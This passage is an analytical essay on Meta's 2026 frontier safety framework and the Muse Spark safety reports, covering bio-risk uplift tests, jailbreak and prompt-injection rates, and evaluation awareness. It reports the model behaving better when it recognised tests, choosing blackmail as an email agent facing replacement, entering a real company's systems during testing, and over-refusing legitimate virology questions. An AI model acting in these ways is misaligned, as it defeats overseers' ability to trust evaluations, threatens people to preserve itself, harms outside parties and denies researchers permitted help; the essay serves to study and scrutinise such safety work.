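| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk | Restrict access to the weights, and continue development only if the risks are acceptable |
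| High | Release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Protect the weights, and release the model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Nothing specific, and it may release the model |

According to Meta's list of changes, the new rules replace "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". The new labels look weaker, but the change to the release rule is smaller than it appears, because the 2025 rules already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate.

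The new rules are also stricter in one way, because the main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, rather than whether it would "uniquely enable" one. A model that gives terrorists a lot of help they could also have got from a corrupt chemist doesn't uniquely enable their attack, but it may well contribute substantially. More models should therefore count as high risk, though Meta decides for itself whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

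Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk decides whether to release a model. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs TBD Lab, so the executive in charge of building the largest models can approve their release. Zuckerberg partly addressed this problem in August 2026 by promising that the board would approve the safety criteria.

When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, it cited a third set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta wrote that the model met the thresholds for release, but its announcement did not include those thresholds or explain how they differ from April's. The announcement therefore doesn't show whether the thresholds had become harder or easier to meet.

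### Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, but Meta had already presented it publicly on launch day, 8 April, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The later date may mean that the full text was late or that Meta revised it.

The safety team tested three versions of the model. The first was Muse Spark without any outside filters. The second was a "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse, which the team used because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. The third was Meta AI, the finished assistant with all its safeguards.

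Several of the biology tests resemble difficult exams. On one about troubleshooting virology experiments, Muse Spark scored 49.7 percent, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and well above human experts. Such a score is hard to interpret because the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

Meta therefore worked with Faculty, a British AI company, on 44 tasks about the steps where an attacker is most likely to fail, from producing a dangerous substance to avoiding discovery. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task. Meta called a model's answers to a task "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the points on average. The table shows on how many tasks the answers reached that level.

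| Kind of task | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical (15 tasks) | 10 | 8 |
| Biological (16 tasks) | 8 | 9 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack (13 tasks) | 12 | 12 |

Based on these and the other results, Meta concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to a chemical or biological attack, and rated it high risk before safeguards. This supports Wang's statement that Muse Spark had raised concerns about biology.

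It is weaker support for keeping the weights closed, because an open-weight model, which Meta does not name, reached the "possibly enabling" level on 29 of the 44 tasks, compared with 30 for Muse Spark. Anyone looking for this kind of help could already download a model about as useful. Meta could reply that one dangerous open model does not justify releasing another, and its own rules would have stopped it from releasing a high-risk model whose safeguards users could remove.

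The scores could be too low or too high. Meta tested the models without internet access or other tools, so a real attacker might get more useful answers from them. Meta also ignored "critical failures", mistakes that would ruin an attempt, because its experts disagreed about how to define them, so an answer could pass even if following it would fail. The unnamed open model graded all the answers, including its own.

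### What the safeguards achieved

After Meta added safeguards, Meta AI refused 98.0 percent of the 501 prompts in BioTIER, a test using requests that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The framework's example of an acceptable result is 80 percent. When Meta disguised the prompts in five standard ways, such as writing them as poems, the assistant still refused more than 90 percent with each method, against a minimum of 40 percent.

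These disguises follow fixed templates, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to each refusal. Meta tested that kind of attack by having another AI system adjust its approach over several turns, using general requests that broke Meta's content rules. Muse Spark complied 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The test left out Meta AI's outer defenses, but it still suggests that the 98 percent figure shouldn't be read as protection against someone who keeps trying.

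Meta's comparisons with competitors on refusals also favor Meta, because it tested its own finished assistant but accessed competitors' models through their APIs, which leave out any additional safeguards in the competitors' own apps. GPT-5.4 refused about 75 percent of the BioTIER prompts through the API and might refuse more in ChatGPT.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, marked 63 of the 101 text questions in the virology test as ones a model should refuse. Meta AI refused 86.7 percent of those 63, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 47.6 percent, and GPT-5.4 refused 8.6 percent. A virologist with a legitimate question about a dangerous virus would therefore get much less help from Meta AI than from the other two models. Meta says it may give verified researchers wider access.

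Meta rated the risk of cyberattacks and loss of control as moderate or lower even before safeguards. Muse Spark solved 65.4 percent of the puzzles in Cybench, a common hacking test, but completed none of ten longer attacks that required it to move through several connected machines. It also did badly when asked to pursue a hidden goal alongside its main task.

Meta disclosed much less about everyday harms, though many more of its users will encounter them than will ever ask about a pathogen. It tested the assistant on subjects such as violence and child safety but published no figures, writing only that the assistant met its internal standards.

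### A model that often recognized tests

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, ran its own alignment tests on Muse Spark. According to Meta, Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had ever observed, meaning that the model often recognized it was being tested. Muse Spark's written reasoning referred to scenarios as "alignment tests", named Apollo and other organizations, and gave being in a safety test as a reason to behave well.

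Muse Spark behaved deceptively in only 1.6 percent of cases on DeceptionBench, but in about 36 percent of cases it wrote that the situation might be a test. Good behavior in a test that a model recognizes is weak evidence of how it will behave with ordinary users.

Meta's framework includes a threat scenario in which a model's behavior in tests consistently fails to predict its behavior in use. Meta lists evaluation awareness as one of the abilities that could cause this.

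Meta followed up by having another language model read Muse Spark's reasoning and flag cases where Muse Spark said it suspected it was being tested. Meta then compared results for the flagged and unflagged cases within each test. The difference was statistically significant in three tests, and Muse Spark did better in the flagged cases in all three.

| Test | When it mentioned a test | When it didn't |
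|---|---|---|
| Declined questions that it should decline (AbstentionBench) | 82% | 57% |
| Described an image that was missing (CharXiv) | 14% | 32% |
| Score for following the right instructions when they conflict (IHEval) | 87% | 82% |

Meta describes this as an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations. That makes the problem sound rarer than it was, because the 20 include tests in which Muse Spark never mentioned being tested, so there was nothing to compare. The effect appeared in a third of the nine evaluations in Meta's results table, although its detailed analysis refers to ten.

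Some of the other six comparisons could hardly have shown an effect of evaluation awareness, so their results don't show that it made no difference. In two of them, Muse Spark voiced suspicion that it was being tested in only three of 834 cases in one and three of 1,319 in the other. On a test of cheating at programming, it never cheated, so its suspicions could not have lowered the rate.

The numbers can also be read more reassuringly, because Muse Spark voiced suspicion on only 100 of the 1,178 AbstentionBench questions. Its overall score was about 59 percent, and would have been 57 percent if it had done no better on those 100 than on the others. The suspicion also may not have caused the better answers, since a question with an obvious trick is both more likely to look like a test and easier to get right. Meta warns that its analysis is preliminary and cannot establish cause.

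However, this all depends on Muse Spark writing down when it suspects a test. Meta acknowledges that a model could recognize a test and act on that without mentioning it. If that happened, some of the answers in the right-hand column also came from a model that had recognized the test. A better experiment would vary how much the same scenario looks like a test and check whether the model's behavior changes. Researchers can now also try to suppress Muse Spark Open's internal recognition of tests.

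Muse Spark's responses included suspicion that it was being tested in an average of 17.6 percent of cases on public tests and 1.0 percent on Meta's unpublished ones. Its training data may have included information about the public tests, or Meta's scenarios may be more realistic. FAIR's AbstentionBench is one of the public tests. Publishing a test lets other scientists check and use it, but it also makes the test less reliable for later models whose training data may include information about it, which is a good scientific reason to keep some test material private.

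In Meta's tests of dangerous abilities, the model almost never said it suspected it was being tested, and Meta found no good evidence that it was deliberately underperforming. These findings matter most for the risks Meta rated moderate, because a model that hid its abilities would make its risks look too low. This is less of a concern for chemical and biological risk, which Meta had already rated high.

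Apollo also looked for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its developers don't share. It found limited scheming in realistic settings and much more when Muse Spark had a strong goal and a good opportunity. In another test, Muse Spark acted as an email agent at a fictional company that planned to replace it or give it conflicting goals. Muse Spark took a harmful action, such as blackmail, in 47.7 percent of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

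The framework's example of an acceptable result on that test is 50 percent or less, for models that have reached a certain level of ability. Muse Spark scored just under that, with a margin of error of about five points. The limit is lenient, since it permits harm in half the cases and two competitors scored zero. Meta pointed out that Muse Spark didn't yet work as that kind of agent and said it was training the model to accept correction.

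### The later reports

In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covered the model's Contemplating mode. The chemical and biological risk before safeguards was still high. Meta ran fewer tests this time and assumed that the new mode was no better at hacking than the original model, because people could use it only through a chat page without hacking tools. On a test of whether a model lies under pressure, honest behavior fell from 89.1 to 82.5 percent.

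Version 1.1 was a bigger step because Meta let outside developers connect it to their own tools and build agents with it. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), Meta again rated chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, and wrote that it could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity. Loss of control risk remained moderate or lower, and Meta judged that all three risks were at that level with safeguards in place. The table compares the two versions using figures from the July report.

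| Test | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles solved (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Attacks completed across several machines (CyScenarioBench) | 0% | 0.5% |
| Harmful actions as a company's email agent | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Planted instructions that hijacked the model (AgentDojo) | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Dangerous biology requests refused (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions refused | 11.0% | 5.7% |

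Version 1.1 was much better at hacking puzzles, though it still trailed the strongest models on harder work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 26 percent of the attacks across several machines. Meta's higher risk rating was therefore fairly cautious, and the company could easily have defended a lower one with the 0.5 percent figure.

The fall in harmful actions from 47.7 to 1.1 percent is the most striking result, but also the hardest to interpret because of evaluation awareness. Meta said in April that it was working on this behavior, and the training may have succeeded. But the email-agent test is public and well known, so version 1.1 may also have become better at recognizing it. Meta added some unfamiliar scenarios to its July tests, which is a good way to check for this.

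Under the April framework, Meta must write a new report only for a substantial increase in computing power or ability, or when a model crosses a risk threshold. A small update keeps the risk rating of the model it builds on. In September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 but held back its most intensive reasoning mode, saying it would follow after more safety testing (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026).

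Outsiders need the report on Muse Spark Open most, because anyone can now download the weights. In April and June, Meta did not test what would happen if somebody retrained the model to be harmful, because users did not have the weights. Before Meta releases a model's weights, the April framework requires it to consider attackers who might retrain the model, and to try training the model in dangerous subjects itself to see how capable it could become.

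Meta published detailed safety results in the model card on 15 October and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It is unclear whether that report had come out by early December. Outsiders can't properly judge the claim that the biological risk was low enough for an open release until they can read how Meta tried to remove the model's safeguards and how far it succeeded.

### A break-in during testing

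In August 2026, CNN reported that a Meta model had entered a real company's systems during a test (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta confirmed the incident. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, released in July with the warning about cybersecurity.

The incident shows that a model with a low score on a hacking test can still do harm. Version 1.1 almost never completed the long attacks in CyScenarioBench, but a real company may have weaker defenses than a test designed to be difficult. A break-in during a test may also result more from how the testers set up the model's internet access than from the model's own tendencies.

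It is unclear whether Meta published its own account of what happened or revised the July report. In the April framework, Meta promised to update a report promptly if the model was "involved in a major incident", but did not define "major". A useful account would cover what the model was asked to do, whether it had signs that the target was real, how long the access lasted and what Meta changed afterward. Outsiders need that information to tell a mistake in the test from a fault in the model.

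### Why Meta began to report more

Meta gives transparency as its reason for publishing the reports. In April it promised to share what it found, how it tested its models and where its tests fell short. Meta's convictions may have changed, since Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. But a company publishing for other reasons would say much the same, so the statement is weak evidence of Meta's motives.

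New staff are a more concrete explanation. The contact for the April report is Summer Yue, who had worked on safety at Scale AI. Teams within Meta Superintelligence Labs wrote the report, and the lab had recruited heavily from competitors where long safety reports were already normal. People who had worked with such reports probably wanted to write them at Meta too.

The strongest explanation for why these reports exist is California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and to justify any important change to it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments. Meta published its new framework and first Muse report about three months after the law took effect.

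The framework's wording also suggests the influence of SB 53. Meta now defines a "frontier" model in nearly the same way as the law, as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took at least 10²⁶ operations. It promises to send authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI, which the law also requires. Its new whistleblower protections cover any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, a phrase that also appears in SB 53.

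But Meta published much more than the law requires. SB 53 would not have required it to report that Muse Spark turned to blackmail and other harmful actions in nearly half of the email-agent cases, or that Apollo had found record levels of evaluation awareness. Meta also included personality tests and records of the model talking to itself. Most likely, Meta published reports because the law required it to, and its new staff made them long and fairly candid. The law does not explain everything, though, because Meta wrote its 2025 framework before California passed SB 53.

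If the law is the main reason Meta reports on its models' safety, Meta should keep reporting on major new models whoever works there, but may disclose little about matters the law doesn't cover. The break-in is probably one of them. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines them narrowly, mostly in terms of injury, death or catastrophic risk, and the state does not have to publish the reports. A detailed public account of the break-in from Meta would therefore be good evidence that it discloses things by choice.

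### Europe and the outside grades

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta still has to obey the Act itself. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that releasing the weights doesn't change this, because the exemption for open-source models doesn't cover frontier models. The framework Meta wrote nine months after its refusal also resembles the code in places. For example, both call for a new assessment every twelve months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. Meta seems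 to have objected more to being bound by the code than to many of its requirements.

Outside graders have rated Meta poorly. The Future of Life Institute gave it an F in its first AI Safety Index, in December 2024, and a D in both 2025 editions, when no company did better than a C+. The institute wants much slower AI development than Meta does, and Meta might dispute its standards, but Meta did badly even compared with competitors judged by them. Meta also scored low in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

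All of these grades came before the first Muse report. They are good evidence that Meta disclosed little about safety in the Llama years, but they don't cover its 2026 reports. Meta would probably get more credit for disclosure now. It shouldn't get more credit for safety just because the reports are long, since a detailed report can describe an unsafe model.

### What other researchers can use

The Muse reports contain results that other scientists would struggle to get. Meta ran the same tests on its own models and its main competitors', which takes a lot of money and computing power. It also has access to Muse Spark's full reasoning, which it used to study evaluation awareness. It could not do the same for competing models because their developers don't share the full reasoning. The 44 tasks on obstacles to an attack are also useful, and another developer could build its own set from Meta's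 description.

Scientists can't repeat most of the work, though. Meta keeps the 44 tasks secret and ran them on isolated computers, and nobody outside the company had the weights of any Muse Spark model until October. Meta also withholds a full description of its chemical and biological safeguards, because details would help people get around them. That is sensible, but it means other developers can learn from the 98 percent refusal rate only that such a result is possible.

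Much of what Meta leaves out would not help an attacker. In April Meta wrote that it had trained Muse Spark on its safety rules and the reasons behind them, so that the model could handle situations the rules did not cover. Other developers would want to know how well this works. Meta could test it by training one version on the rules alone and another on both, then comparing them in unfamiliar situations, but the post includes no such comparison. FAIR's papers on prompt injection and on faulty reasoning did include comparisons of this kind, which is why other scientists can build on them.

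Meta has explained one part of its safety work in a form that other companies could copy and use with different models. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the protections around the personal agent that Meta had developed under the name Hatch. Meta designed them on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated part of its own cloud computer, never receives the user's real passwords, and can reach the outside world only through a separate program that it can't override. Meta also pays outsiders up to $300,000 for finding flaws in the agent, so its claims will get some independent testing.

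By contrast, Meta chose nearly all the tests of its own models, ran most of them and decided which results to publish. The April report's least flattering finding about the tests themselves came from Apollo, an outside organization.
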